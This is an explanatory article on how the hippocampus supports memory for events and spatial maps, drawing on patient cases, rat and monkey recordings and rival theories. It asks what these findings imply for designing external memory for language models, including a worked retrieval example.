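# Hippocampal Memory and Navigation as a Model for Artificial Memory Systems

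## How the hippocampus and language models store information

The hippocampus is a structure in the temporal lobe on each side of the brain that people need to form new memories of events and new maps of places. Researchers discovered its role in memory by accident, in patients who stopped forming memories after brain surgery. They discovered its role in mapping by recording single cells in rats. Researchers have disagreed ever since about whether these are two functions or one.

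The dispute now matters to engineers too. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, keeps nothing from one conversation to the next unless its developers give it a separate memory store, and several research groups have looked to the hippocampus for ideas about how to design one. If one brain circuit handles both places and events, should engineers build a language model's memory like a map?

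### The path of one experience through the hippocampus

When someone runs into an old colleague in a station café, the face, the voice and the room each activate a different part of the cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain. *Neural computation in the mammalian hippocampus* (Kunze and Treves, 2024) describes the hippocampus as taking a snapshot of this scattered activity, a view that goes back to a theory the neuroscientist David Marr published in 1971. On this view, the hippocampus can store such a combination in one go, which the cortex cannot do by itself.

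The signals first converge on the entorhinal cortex, which carries most of the signals between the hippocampus and the rest of the cortex. In rats, many cells in its medial part track the animal's position, while cells in its lateral part typically respond to things such as odours and objects (Bush, Barry and Burgess, *What do grid cells contribute to place cell firing?*, 2014). Loosely, the medial part receives information about the café and the lateral part receives information about the colleague.

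From there the activity goes to the dentate gyrus, which in a rat has about 1.2 million cells on each side of the brain. The next field, CA3, has about 220,000, counting its small neighbour CA2. Modellers think the dentate gyrus does pattern separation, which means giving similar experiences distinct codes, so that today's meeting in a café isn't confused with last month's meeting there. It sends its code to CA3 through very few connections, at most about 40 per receiving cell, but each is unusually strong.

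CA3 cells connect heavily to each other. In rats, about three quarters of the connections onto a CA3 cell come from other CA3 cells. If the links between cells that fire together grow stronger, some of those cells can later reactivate the rest, so the smell of the café brings back the memory of the colleague. Recovering a full stored pattern from a partial or noisy cue is called pattern completion, and the leading theory since the late 1980s has been that CA3 does this.

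CA1 has almost no such cross-connections. It receives CA3's output and direct input from the entorhinal cortex. Its role is uncertain. A common proposal is that CA1 turns the recovered pattern into a form the cortex can use, but Kunze and Treves describe ideas about its contribution as vague, despite many recordings. CA1 sends activity back to the deeper layers of the entorhinal cortex, partly through the neighbouring subiculum, and from there it reaches the cortical areas that first processed the experience.

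The loop also has direct connections from the entorhinal cortex to CA3 and CA1, so a single burst of entorhinal activity can in principle reach CA1 three times: directly, through CA3, and through the dentate gyrus and then CA3.

Most of this detail comes from laboratory rodents, and the wiring is specific to mammals. Birds that hide food have a relatively large hippocampus and lose track of their hiding places when it is damaged, but the bird hippocampus lacks the sequence of dentate gyrus, CA3 and CA1. Different circuits have apparently evolved to do much the same work, which is a reason for caution about copying the mammalian circuit part by part.

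### Memory loss, place cells and the cognitive map

In September 1953 the surgeon William Scoville removed the inner part of both temporal lobes, reaching 8 cm back from the tips, from a man in his twenties with disabling epilepsy, known as H.M. *Loss of Recent Memory After Bilateral Hippocampal Lesions* (Scoville and Milner, 1957) describes the psychologist Brenda Milner's examination of him nineteen months later. He gave the date as March 1953 and denied that anyone had spoken to him, though he had just been talking to another doctor. His IQ was 112, slightly higher than before the operation, but he scored 67 on a memory scale whose average is 100, and once he turned to a new task he could not recall the one before. He had also lost his memory of part of the three years before the surgery, while his early memories seemed normal.

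The other patients strengthen the evidence from H.M. Across nine people who had operations on both sides of the brain, Scoville and Milner found that memory loss grew with the amount of hippocampus removed. One woman, whose surgeon stopped at 4 cm and spared the hippocampal region, scored 125 on the same memory scale.

According to *Compensating for Language Deficits in Amnesia I*, a study of H.M.'s language, his operation also destroyed nearly all of the amygdala, a neighbouring structure. It left roughly the rear half of the main body of the hippocampus in place, but how well that tissue worked is unknown. Researchers then tried to reproduce his amnesia in animals and largely failed, as *Memory, modelling and Marr* recounts. Hippocampal damage did reliably impair some kinds of spatial memory in animals.

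In *The hippocampus as a spatial map*, O'Keefe and Dostrovsky (1971) used fine electrodes to record 76 units (roughly, single cells) in the hippocampus of 23 rats as each animal moved about on a 24 by 36 cm platform. Eight units fired only, or mostly, when the rat was in one part of the platform and facing a particular way. The clearest of the eight also required a hand lightly restraining the rat, and it stopped firing when the lights went off. Eight of 76 units is little evidence for a theory, and O'Keefe and Dostrovsky called it preliminary, but they still proposed that the hippocampus gives the rest of the brain a "spatial reference map" and that an animal without it must fall back on rules such as turning left at the junction.

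The finding has held up very well. Such a neuron, now called a place cell, typically fires in one area of an environment, and in open spaces it does so whichever way the animal faces. Bush and colleagues estimate that about 90% of the main cells in the upper (dorsal) hippocampus can act as place cells, with 15 to 50% of them active in any one environment. When the animal moves to a different environment, a different subset becomes active, with no evident relation between the old firing places and the new. Researchers still disagree about what this means for the hippocampus's basic function.

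The idea of a mental map is older than the recordings. The American psychologist Edward Tolman named it in a 1948 article, "Cognitive Maps in Rats and Men", in which he argued that rats learn the layout of a maze and not just a sequence of turns. His best-known evidence was the sunburst maze of 1946, in which rats first learned a roundabout path to food. When that path was blocked and a fan of new alleys was opened, many rats chose one that led close to where the food had been. According to *A historical examination of the evidence for cognitive maps*, textbooks present this result as conclusive and omit the follow-up studies, whose results are much less clear-cut, and the 1946 paper did not use the term "cognitive map". Delmore (2025), in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, adds that reading the 1948 article as an early work of modern cognitive psychology badly distorts it.

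John O'Keefe and Lynn Nadel gave the term "cognitive map" a precise meaning in their 1978 book *The Hippocampus as a Cognitive Map*. In a summary of the book, O'Keefe and Nadel (1979) define a map as a set of place representations connected by rules that stand for the distances and directions among them. An animal with such a map can locate itself, record what it finds at each place, and reach a goal by any available route, including one it has never taken. They also wanted the theory to cover more than space, and supposed that in humans one hemisphere builds spatial maps and the other builds "semantic maps" that support language. O'Keefe is still extending the theory in a chapter of Nadel and Aronowitz's *Space, Time, and Memory* (2025). He thinks a map can support human memory for events only if it is combined with a time stamp, a representation of the self, the ability to shift one's viewpoint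 to other places in the map, and language.

In *Microstructure of a spatial map in the entorhinal cortex*, Hafting, Fyhn and colleagues (2005) found a possible way for the brain to measure distances in its map, one step upstream of the hippocampus. They recorded 211 cells from 14 rats, some of which ran in a circular enclosure two metres across, large enough to reveal a pattern that smaller boxes had hidden. Each grid cell fired at many places, which formed a regular lattice of equilateral triangles covering the whole floor. The lattices of neighbouring cells had the same spacing and orientation but were shifted relative to one another, so a handful of cells together covered every spot.

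When experimenters rotated a card on the wall by 90 degrees, the lattices of all 24 grid cells they recorded turned with it. When they switched off the lights, the lattices persisted and shifted only slightly. The most likely explanation is path integration, in which an animal updates its estimate of position from its own movements, with landmarks setting the starting point. Bush and colleagues argue that place cells do not arise simply from adding up grid cell activity, because they keep firing in their usual places, largely unaffected, when stable grid activity disappears.

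### Where a language model keeps information

A language model has nothing that corresponds neatly to this loop. Its information sits in up to three places.

Most of what a language model has learned is in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed while people use the model. No single weight holds a fact. *The AI Hippocampus* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of memory in language models, calls this implicit memory and compares it to the neocortex, the part of the cortex that holds long-term general knowledge. The survey cites experiments in which a model's capacity for facts grew in proportion to its size, and in which memorising every public fact through ordinary training looked nearly impossible. Adding one new fact means retraining or editing the weights.

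The second place is the context window, the text that a model can take into account at one time. It includes the user's question, the conversation so far and any documents supplied with them. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, has a window of one million tokens (words or pieces of words), according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*. That is enough for several long novels. A small archive can go in whole, which makes the window a real alternative to a specially designed memory system. But many archives are far larger than a million tokens, and at the model's list price of $8 per million input tokens, filling the window costs about $8 a question, or less when the provider can reuse text it has already processed.

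Developers can therefore give a language model an external store, a collection of text outside the model that a program can search. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) searches this store and puts the results in the model's context window. Its simplest form, plain retrieval, ranks passages by keyword match or by embedding and uses no graph or hierarchy. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text. A separate trained model produces the embeddings, giving similar lists to texts with similar meanings.

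Suppose an office assistant has three notes on file and a user asks, "When is Priya's office closed?" Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers that no one can label, but three invented numbers per embedding are enough to show the procedure.

| Note | Embedding | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|
| Priya moved to the Lisbon office in March. | (0.8, 0.6, 0.0) | 0.86 |
| Priya is on holiday until Friday. | (0.6, 0.0, 0.8) | 0.82 |
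| The Lisbon office closes for the first half of August. | (0.0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0.70 |

Before anyone asks anything, the program has cut the archive into passages, computed an embedding for each, and saved the embedding next to the text. When the question arrives, the program embeds it too, here as (0.7, 0.5, 0.5). It then compares the question *q* with each passage *d*, usually by the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

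$$\cos(q,d)=\frac{q\cdot d}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert}$$

These lists all have a length of 1 or very close to it, so the cosine is approximately the sum of the products. For the first note, that is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0, or 0.86. The program sorts the scores and pastes the best few notes (say two) into the context window above the question. The model then writes its answer using the text in that window.

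In this case the model has the notes about Priya being in Lisbon and on holiday, but not the note with the answer, which ranked third because it never mentions Priya. Fetching every note would work with three, but with three million the missing note could be hundreds of places down the ranking, and only the first note connects it to the question.

### Associative memory and map-like memory

Jia and colleagues say that retrieval systems of this kind serve as an "AI Hippocampus" because the store takes in new information quickly and works as an index, while the weights change slowly. The comparison is reasonable at that level, but the two kinds of index differ. On the theory they draw on, the hippocampus binds together elements of an experience that the cortex holds. A RAG store holds the passages themselves and does not point to anything in the model's weights.

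Discussions of hippocampal memory tend to conflate two properties, being associative and being map-like. An associative memory returns a whole item when given part of it or something linked to it. A map-like memory gives its items positions or links in a structure, and uses that structure to find or infer items. Plain retrieval is associative, since half of a remembered sentence will usually bring back the full note. It is not map-like, because it has no way to step from Priya to Lisbon and from Lisbon to August. A printed underground map with an alphabetical list of stations is map-like but not associative. The list is no help to someone who misspells a station's name, but anyone who finds the station can work out a journey that no one has made. CA3's theoretical role is associative, while place and grid cells are evidence for something map-like, so evidence for one property is not evidence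 for the other.

O'Keefe and Nadel made a related distinction between the hippocampal map and what they called taxon systems, which they placed outside the hippocampus. A taxon system stores items with similar features in the same or neighbouring circuits, so similar items interfere with one another, and it strengthens each item gradually. The map files items by where the animal met them, so similar items from different places stay apart, and it stores an item completely after one exposure. Under their theory, plain retrieval from an embedding store is at best half hippocampal. The store writes a note in a single step, as the map does, but it files notes by similarity, as taxon systems do, and so it also confuses similar notes.

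Engineers have tried to supply the missing half in several ways, each borrowing a different mechanism, and a proposal of this sort can be right in one respect and wrong in another. So each mechanism faces the same three questions:

1. Is the claim about the brain well supported?
2. Does the artificial system compute the same thing, or does it share only a name with the brain mechanism?
3. Does that particular part improve measured performance, once other changes to the system are set aside?

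Whether the biology is right, whether a system copies it faithfully, and whether the system performs better as a result are largely separate questions. A team could copy a well-established circuit faithfully and gain nothing, because a model that can read a million tokens already handles the problem another way. A team could also start from a doubtful interpretation of the rat data and build a better search program. The test results would then justify the design, and the hippocampus would have supplied only the idea.

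## Evidence that one brain circuit serves both places and events

H.M.'s operation left him unable to remember new events, and the cells that O'Keefe and Dostrovsky recorded in rats tracked places. These findings only weakly suggest that a single circuit serves both functions, because one comes from a human with brain damage and the other from healthy rats. Better evidence has to come from studying both functions in the same species, and ideally in the same cells.

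### Damage to the hippocampus

The standard test of place learning in rats uses a pool. In *Place Navigation Impaired in Rats with Hippocampal Lesions*, Morris, Garrud and colleagues (1982) filled a large circular tank with opaque water and hid a small platform just below the surface. A healthy rat can't see, hear or smell the platform, but within a few trials it learns to swim straight there, even from a new starting point. Rats never learn this if the platform moves at random between trials, so they must be relying on its fixed position in the room. Rats without a hippocampus had severe and lasting trouble finding the platform. Morris and colleagues also tested rats with a visible platform, which let them separate this trouble with places from problems with swimming, motivation or reward.

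O'Keefe and Nadel expected an animal without a hippocampus to navigate by methods that need no map, such as heading for a light. Pearce, Roberts and Good (1998), in *Hippocampal lesions disrupt navigation based on cognitive maps but not heading vectors*, tested another such method, the heading vector, which gives the goal's direction and distance from a single landmark. Rats with hippocampal lesions could still use heading vectors, but they had trouble when they needed the goal's geometric relation to two or more landmarks. So even in rats, the deficit is fairly specific to map-like navigation.

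O'Keefe's laboratory has since built a stricter test, which he describes in his chapter of Nadel and Aronowitz's book. The honeycomb maze has 37 hexagonal platforms that experimenters can raise and lower individually. While the rat stands on one platform, two neighbouring ones rise, and the rat should step onto whichever is closer to the direction of the goal. Then two more rise, and so on. Because the experimenters control every choice, the rat can't succeed by repeating a memorised series of turns. Rats with hippocampal lesions learned the task much less well than healthy rats, and they fell further behind when the goal was distant, when the two platforms lay at similar angles, and when neither pointed at the goal.

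Episodic memory, the memory of a particular event with its setting and order, is harder to test in rats because they can't report what they recollect. Researchers instead test whether rats can combine what happened with where and when it happened. Ergorul and Eichenbaum had rats sample a series of odours, each in its own place, and later offered them pairs of odours in the original places to see whether they remembered which came earlier. Healthy rats used odour and place together to judge the order, but rats with hippocampal damage could not combine them effectively, as Morales-Calva and Leal describe in *Tell me why* (2024). This is evidence for both functions in one species if the odour task is a fair substitute for remembering an event.

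Hippocampal damage impairs people's memory for new events and, according to *Solving the detour problem in navigation*, their ability to learn their way around a new environment. It may also impair imagination. In 2007 Demis Hassabis, Eleanor Maguire and colleagues asked amnesic patients to imagine scenes, such as lying on a white sandy beach in a tropical bay, and describe them in detail. Healthy volunteers described rich, connected scenes, whereas some patients could imagine only the sky, according to *From memory to prospection*. The patients' main problem was that the fragments they imagined didn't form a coherent space. Hassabis and Maguire suggested that remembering one's past, imagining and navigating might all depend on one core process, which they called scene construction.

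The beach task doesn't require people to recall a past event or find a route, so it seems to test whatever memory and navigation have in common. But other researchers explain the same result without giving space a special role. *Patient HC with developmental amnesia can construct future scenarios* describes a rival theory in which people imagine the future by recombining details of past experiences, so someone who can't retrieve those details has little to combine. *The role of the hippocampus in flexible cognition and social behavior* attributes the fragments to a loss of the ability to recombine stored memories in new ways.

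One of the patients, P01, however, imagined scenes normally despite dense amnesia and the loss of half the volume of both hippocampi. *Imagining fictitious and future experiences* (Maguire, Vargha-Khadem and Hassabis, 2010) reports a second such patient, Jon, who has had amnesia since childhood and has also lost half his hippocampal volume. Both men keep some ability to recognise things they have seen before, and both show activity in their remaining hippocampal tissue, which may be enough for imagining. Researchers also disagree about individual patients. *From memory to prospection* lists H.C., another person with developmental amnesia, among those who could not generate past or future events, but the title of the paper on H.C. states the opposite.

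Older reports don't help much. When someone asked H.M. in 1992 what he would do the next day, he replied "whatever is beneficial", but no one published a formal study of his imagination. Two other amnesic patients, K.C. and D.B., could not picture their own futures, but *Memory, Imagination, and Predicting the Future* points out that both had widespread brain damage, so their difficulty can't be attributed specifically to the hippocampus. A link between the hippocampus and imagined scenes is plausible, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence linking the hippocampus to new memories.

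### Cells that respond to more than place

Recordings from individual cells can show whether the same cells serve both functions, which a lesion study can't do because a lesion removes everything in its path. A cell that only marked a location should fire the same way every time the rat passes through it. In 2000 Emma Wood, Howard Eichenbaum and colleagues tested this in a T-shaped maze, where rats had to turn left on one trial and right on the next to earn a reward. Both kinds of trial began with a run up the same central stem. *Complementary Roles of Hippocampus and Medial Entorhinal Cortex in Episodic Memory* (Lipton and Eichenbaum, 2008) reports that virtually all the hippocampal cells active on the stem fired differently on left-turn and right-turn trials.

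Lipton and Eichenbaum found a weaker effect in their own version of the experiment. Of the 48 hippocampal cells that fired on the stem, 16 fired differently on the two kinds of trial, compared with 23 of 41 in the medial entorhinal cortex, the region that contains grid cells. On average, the researchers could guess the type of trial correctly 63% of the time from a hippocampal cell's firing and 70% of the time from an entorhinal cell's, where chance is 50%. They attributed the variation between studies to differences in training.

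They interpret the firing as a memory signal. Someone who walks to work along the same street every day still remembers what happened on Tuesday separately from what happened on Wednesday, which requires the brain to code different episodes in the same place differently, as the rats' cells do. This interpretation calls for caution because rats can perform this continuous alternation without a hippocampus, as Lipton and Eichenbaum acknowledge, so they do not need to get this information from these cells. The difference in firing might also reflect the coming turn as easily as the memory of the previous one, because a rat that is about to turn left has always just come from the right.

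Global remapping, the reshuffling of place cells between environments, also suggests that one circuit serves both places and events. When the surroundings change only a little, cells in CA3 keep their firing places but fire faster or slower, which is called rate remapping. Grid cells upstream keep their firing positions relative to one another even after a large change. O'Keefe's chapter describes an experiment in which other researchers recorded CA3 cells from rats in eleven rooms. Of 342 cells, 210 fired in at least one room, and each room had its own pattern.

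Remapping on its own doesn't decide between the map theory and the view that the hippocampus is for memory. The rat could have a separate map for each room, or its hippocampus could be giving separate experiences separate codes so that they don't get mixed up.

O'Keefe proposed that one set of cells could do both jobs if which cells fire encodes where the animal is and how fast some of them fire encodes what is there. The best support comes from an experiment by Komorowski and colleagues in which rats learned that an odour signalled a reward in one place but not in another. During training, the share of cells that responded to a particular odour in a particular place rose from 6% to 31%, while the number of ordinary place cells stayed about the same. They concluded that ordinary place cells were turning into odour-in-place cells and new place cells were replacing them. If so, the same cell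 can represent a place and take part in a memory of what happened there.

The human evidence comes from people with epilepsy who had electrodes placed in their brains to find where their seizures begin. In 2008, Hagar Gelbard-Sagiv and colleagues showed such patients short film clips and found cells in the hippocampus and entorhinal cortex that fired selectively during particular clips. When the patients later recalled the clips aloud, in any order and without prompts, the cell that had responded to a clip became active again before the patient began to talk about it. Since nothing on a screen could have triggered the cell, its firing looks like part of the recall.

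Miller and colleagues recorded cells in the medial temporal lobe, the region that contains the hippocampus, while patients moved around a virtual environment and came across items at various locations. Some cells fired at specific virtual locations. When patients later remembered an item linked to one of these locations, the firing associated with that location returned, according to *Electrophysiological signatures of memory reactivation in humans*. Of all the recordings, this one comes closest to showing that the same human cells serve both places and events. The evidence is still correlational. Because the patients were remembering items they had found at particular places, it also doesn't show whether the same would happen for a memory in which place hardly matters.

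### Patients who still know their way around

Several patients with hippocampal damage could still find their way in some places, which suggests that the hippocampus does not contain the map. In 1999 Edmond Teng and Larry Squire tested E.P., a profoundly amnesic man with extensive damage to both hippocampi, on the part of California where he had grown up and which he had left more than fifty years earlier. He did as well as or better than people of his age who had also grown up there and left, even on routes he had to work out because the usual street was blocked. But he had no knowledge of the neighbourhood he had moved to after becoming amnesic.

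K.C., who became amnesic after a head injury, also performed as well as healthy volunteers on most spatial tests of the neighbourhood where he had lived for almost 40 years, but he could not describe it in detail. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* notes that his damage extended beyond both hippocampi to much of the rest of his brain.

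The most demanding case is T.T., a retired London taxi driver. He lost much of his hippocampal function to brain inflammation, and he could no longer imagine scenes. To qualify, London taxi drivers must learn about 25,000 streets within six miles of Charing Cross station, which usually takes three to four years, according to *Acquiring “the Knowledge” of London's Layout Drives Structural Brain Changes*. After his illness, T.T. still recognised London landmarks and knew where they were relative to one another. In 2006, Maguire and colleagues had him drive through a simulation of the city. He did well on the main roads but got lost when a route depended on smaller streets.

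These cases show that a person without a working hippocampus can keep a map and use it to find new routes. They don't show that such a person can learn a new map, and E.P. never learned his new neighbourhood. The simplest explanation is that the hippocampus is necessary for learning a layout and that years of use leave a version of it elsewhere in the brain. The cases of K.C. and T.T. suggest that this version may be rough, with the main roads and landmarks but without the detail. Brain imaging fits the idea that navigation doesn't always depend on the hippocampus. Taking a detour is the classic sign of a mental map, yet of the nine imaging studies that *Solving the detour problem in navigation* reviews, none found more hippocampal activity when people needed a detour than when they did not. This is weak evidence on its own, because a structure can be equally active in two conditions and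 still be essential to one.

Rats don't show the same pattern. Hippocampal lesions impair their memory for a platform's location whether they learned it recently or long ago, even in experiments that began training as soon as the animals were weaned. The difference may arise because the rats swam in a pool for only a few weeks, while people live in a town for decades, or because people can rely on general knowledge that rats don't have, such as street names. Either way, the rat result alone doesn't show that human maps stay in the hippocampus permanently.

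*Transient topographical disorientation due to right‐sided hippocampal hemorrhage* reports a case opposite to that of E.P., who lost his memory but could still find his way. H.W., a 55-year-old man, was driving home from work when his surroundings suddenly stopped feeling familiar. He had severe trouble with spatial orientation but no amnesia. The two cases do not form a clean double dissociation, because H.W.'s bleed was small, on one side, and extended into the neighbouring parahippocampal cortex, which responds strongly to scenes. Damage there may explain his symptoms.

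A study of healthy London taxi drivers suggests that memory for places and memory for events may compete for a shared resource. *Navigational expertise may compromise anterograde associative memory* compared the drivers with similar people who did not drive taxis. The drivers were better at judging which of two landmarks was closer to a third, but worse at remembering pairs of words, both immediately and after a delay. They also had less grey matter in the front part of the hippocampus, and drivers with more years on the job had less of it. Competition would explain these results, but a comparison between groups can't rule out that people who are good with places and poor with words are more likely to become taxi drivers.

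### Cells that respond to where a monkey looks

Rat place cells fire according to where the animal is. Edmund Rolls, a neuroscientist who has recorded from monkeys since the 1980s, thinks this description is wrong for primates. His *Hippocampal Revolutions* describes spatial view cells, which fire when the animal looks at a particular location, largely regardless of where it is standing. In the experiments, monkeys walked freely around a 2.5 by 2.5 metre area of a furnished laboratory and looked for food on the floor, as rats do in place-cell experiments. The experimenters could also stop a monkey in one spot and measure a cell's firing as its eyes moved. Over half a second, one cell's firing carried about 0.2 bits of information on where the monkey was looking and 0.001 bits on where it was.

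The cells can fire without current visual input. When the experimenters turned out the lights and drew curtains around the room, cells still fired as the monkey turned its eyes towards the location it could no longer see. This lasted a few minutes, until the monkey's sense of position drifted, at about the same time as the experimenters lost their own bearings in the dark.

Rolls attributes the difference between species to their eyes. Primates have a fovea, a small area of very sharp vision, so the features a monkey sees clearly at any moment belong to one spot. A rat has no fovea and sees about 270 degrees of its surroundings, and the combination of features in such a wide view identifies the rat's location. The same kind of network could therefore produce place cells in rats and view cells in monkeys. Chickadees also have a fovea, and researchers have found cells in these birds that respond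 to the sight of a food store only while it still contains food.

View cells suit memory for events because people can remember what they saw on the far side of a street they never crossed. Cells that mark only a person's own position could not record that. The evidence for view cells in monkeys is good, and several other laboratories have now found similar cells in monkeys, including marmosets. The evidence in people is less clear. Some neurons responded to the sight of distant locations in a treasure-hunt game on a computer. But in most human recordings the patient stays in one place and looks at a screen, so view cells are much more likely to be detected than place cells. Rolls himself found a few monkey cells that tracked position, and he does not rule out place cells in primates.

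### Rival explanations

Researchers mostly agree on these findings but disagree about what the hippocampus does. O'Keefe and Nadel argue that it evolved as a map and that human memory for events builds on that map. Nadel and the philosopher Sara Aronowitz argue that place has this special role because an animal can return to the same place but never to the same time, so it can use what it remembers happening there. They cite an experiment in which rats received a shock in an unfamiliar box. Rats that had two minutes to explore the box before the shock learned to fear the box, but rats shocked soon after entering did not, which suggests that they needed to learn the place before they could associate an event with it. Animals in unpredictable surroundings rely less on place. River fish, for instance, use landmarks less than pond fish do.

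In 2008, Lipton and Eichenbaum raised a serious objection to this theory. They argued that place cells make a poor map because most are sensitive to the animal's direction and speed, neighbouring cells can respond to changes independently of one another, and the cells show where the animal is but not where it wants to go. Ormond and O'Keefe have since answered the last point. They recorded CA1 cells in rats on the honeycomb maze and found that each cell still fired in its own place, but fired most when the rat faced a particular point in the room. The average of these points across many cells lay close to the goal, and firing fell off smoothly as the rat turned away from it. The cells' combined firing therefore gave a value for every direction the rat could take, even before it knew which platforms would rise.

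On trials where the rat then chose wrongly, the pattern was weaker and pointed on average 43 degrees away from the goal, compared with 8 degrees on correct trials. O'Keefe calls this highly suggestive, though not proof, that rats use the pattern to steer. He also speculates that people retrieve memories in the same way, by setting a past event as the goal and navigating towards it from the present. If so, memory and navigation would share an algorithm as well as a brain region.

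Eichenbaum and his colleague Neal Cohen proposed that the hippocampus records relations of every kind, including which things occurred together, in what order and in what setting, and links separate events into networks from which an animal can draw inferences. On this view, spatial relations are one example, and "place cell" is a misleading name. Babichev and Dabaghian (2018) give this idea a mathematical form in *Topological Schemas of Memory Spaces*. They treat memories as regions that can adjoin, overlap or contain one another, and an animal's map of its surroundings as one part of this larger "memory space".

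They also argue that the two camps seem to disagree more than they do because people assume a hippocampal map records exact distances and angles. When experimenters gradually change the shape of an enclosure, place cells keep their relative order. Such a code records what is next to what, which would work as well for events as for places. The honeycomb results are harder to reconcile with this view because they show cells that carry information about direction as well as adjacency.

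The strongest evidence for the relational theory is that hippocampal cells respond to things other than places, including sounds and moments in time. Defenders of a spatial framework reply that animals in these experiments learn the room before they learn anything else, so the nonspatial information could depend on an underlying spatial code.

In his chapter of Nadel and Aronowitz's book, the philosopher Ian Phillips asks whether a memory of an event must be spatial at all. The psychologists David Rubin and Sharda Umanath say it must, because recalling an event means constructing a scene from some viewpoint. Phillips replies that someone can remember the smell of a durian, or hearing a tune, without any sense of where it was. His best example is that a person may vividly recall an idea striking them without knowing where they were at the time.

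The example is evidence against the claim that every event memory has spatial content but not, as Phillips notes, against the claim that the brain organises memories by place. An album arranged by date can contain a photograph that shows nothing about when it was taken. Phillips finds the evidence on how the brain organises memories unsettled, but he leans towards the relational view. Space may organise so much of human memory simply because people live and perceive in space.

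In 2013, György Buzsáki and Edvard Moser partly reconciled these theories by proposing that memory evolved from navigation and still uses the same mechanisms. An animal keeping track of its own path resembles one remembering an episode, because both involve a sequence experienced from one point of view. Crossing the same ground many times to build a map that doesn't depend on any viewpoint resembles building general knowledge from many episodes. The comparison is useful, but it rests mostly on these resemblances, which are not evidence that neurons carry out the same steps in both cases.

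Rolls gives the hippocampus a much narrower role. He thinks the cortex works out the layout of a scene, mainly along a visual pathway that ends in the parahippocampal region, and the hippocampus then stores which object or reward was at which viewed location. *A quantitative theory of the functions of the hippocampal CA3 network* (Rolls, 2013) proposes that this store is CA3, which can link any location with any object in one trial and later recall the combination by pattern completion. Navigation mostly draws on this store. To follow a route, a person recalls a sequence of landmarks and what to do at each.

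This theory explains the patients' symptoms most easily. Rolls suggests that remembering many particular journeys gradually helps the cortex build a geographic map. That would explain how E.P. could remember the layout of his childhood town but never learn that of his new one, and why H.W., whose bleed reached the parahippocampal cortex, lost his sense of place but not his memory. The theory fits the honeycomb maze results less well, because CA1 cells there seem to represent directions to a goal and not just stored pairs. But that finding comes from rats, and Rolls thinks rodents and primates navigate differently.

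### What a shared location proves

Damage to the hippocampus impairs both memory for new events and the learning of new places, so it is reasonable to conclude that both depend on it. This alone is weak evidence for a single mechanism, because surgery or disease can destroy two neighbouring systems at once. Recordings rule out the simplest version of this alternative, in which separate cells handle places and events. Individual cells respond both to places and to what happened there, and in people some place-responsive cells become active again during recall.

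Even so, sharing cells is only one test of whether two abilities are the same. Nora Newcombe and Kim Nguyen list several in another chapter of Nadel and Aronowitz's volume, including whether the abilities vary together across species and whether people who are good at one tend to be good at the other. So far, memory for places and memory for events have not passed all of these tests. P01 and Jon have severe amnesia but can construct imagined scenes, so remembering an event must require something that building a scene does not. The taxi drivers are better with places and worse with word pairs, which fits a shared resource better than a single skill.

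Two functions can also depend on the same neural activity without sharing an algorithm. In 2021 David Tingley, Buzsáki and colleagues reported that clusters of brief bursts in the rat hippocampus, of a type associated with memory, predicted a fall in glucose elsewhere in the body within about ten minutes. This does not imply that regulating glucose is a form of remembering. The same activity can have different effects depending on what receives it, and the location of the cells does not reveal the algorithm, meaning the steps that turn inputs into outputs.

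O'Keefe and Rolls both hold that the hippocampus contributes to memory and navigation, but they disagree about which steps it performs. O'Keefe argues that it calculates directions to a goal, and he treats recall as a form of navigation. Rolls argues that it stores associations and that navigating involves recalling them. Mathematical models such as Vector-HaSH, described later, show that one algorithm could do both jobs, but they can't show that the brain uses one.

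The disagreement between Rolls and O'Keefe affects how an artificial memory should copy the hippocampus. If Rolls is right, the hippocampus supports building an associative memory, and the map belongs elsewhere. If O'Keefe is right, the structure of the map makes the memories findable. The evidence so far from patients and recordings is compatible with both views. The experiment most likely to distinguish the two views would disrupt the directional signal in CA1 while leaving stored associations intact, then test whether memory for events also suffers.

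## Map-like brain codes for sounds, time and concepts

If the hippocampus maps only physical space, its map is of little use to a program that stores an office assistant's notes, which have no physical locations. Several laboratories have looked for place-like and grid-like firing in tasks that involve no travel. Their results show how far the idea of a map applies beyond physical space.

"Map" can mean two things. In the weaker sense, cells fire one after another at successive points of an ordered experience. In the stronger sense, which is O'Keefe and Nadel's, the code is metric, meaning that it also represents distances and directions. Place cells are compatible with either sense. Grid cells are the main reason to think that the brain has a metric for physical space, because equal steps across the floor correspond to equal shifts across the lattice of their firing fields. Evidence of a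 metric code for sounds, time or concepts would therefore be a lattice, or something that behaves like one.

### Rats that move through sound

In *Mapping of a non-spatial dimension by the hippocampal/entorhinal circuit*, Aronov, Nevers and Tank (2017) gave rats a joystick that controlled a tone. Pushing the joystick started a 2 kHz tone, which rose in pitch until the rat let go. Letting go between 15 and 22 kHz earned a drop of water. The pitch rose at different speeds on different trials, so the rats could not succeed by timing their release. The nine rats let go in the right range on about 71% of trials.

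About 40% of 2,208 cells in CA1 and 51% of 1,164 cells in the medial entorhinal cortex changed their firing during the task. Some fired when the rat pushed or released the joystick. Others fired around one frequency, regardless of how quickly the tone reached it. Together, the cells' activity spanned the whole task, as the activity of place cells spans a corridor.

The cells' responses depended on the sound leading to an outcome, not on the sound alone. When the experimenters played the same sweeps to rats that were not doing the task, 1.7% of 295 CA1 cells responded, compared with 31.1% of the same cells during the task. In two other rats, which got a free reward at the end of each sweep, 20.2% of cells responded.

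Some of the cells that took part in the sound task were also place cells or grid cells when the rats looked for food in an open space. But 25% of place cells took part, against 35% of other CA1 cells, so the spatial cells had no special role. Aronov and colleagues found that grid cells with wider firing fields in the open space also had wider fields in the sound task, which suggests a shared mechanism. Grid cells typically had between zero and three fields per sweep, too few to test whether the fields formed a regular lattice. The task did not require a metric, because the rats only had to recognise one range of pitch, and rats can learn tasks of that kind without a hippocampus.

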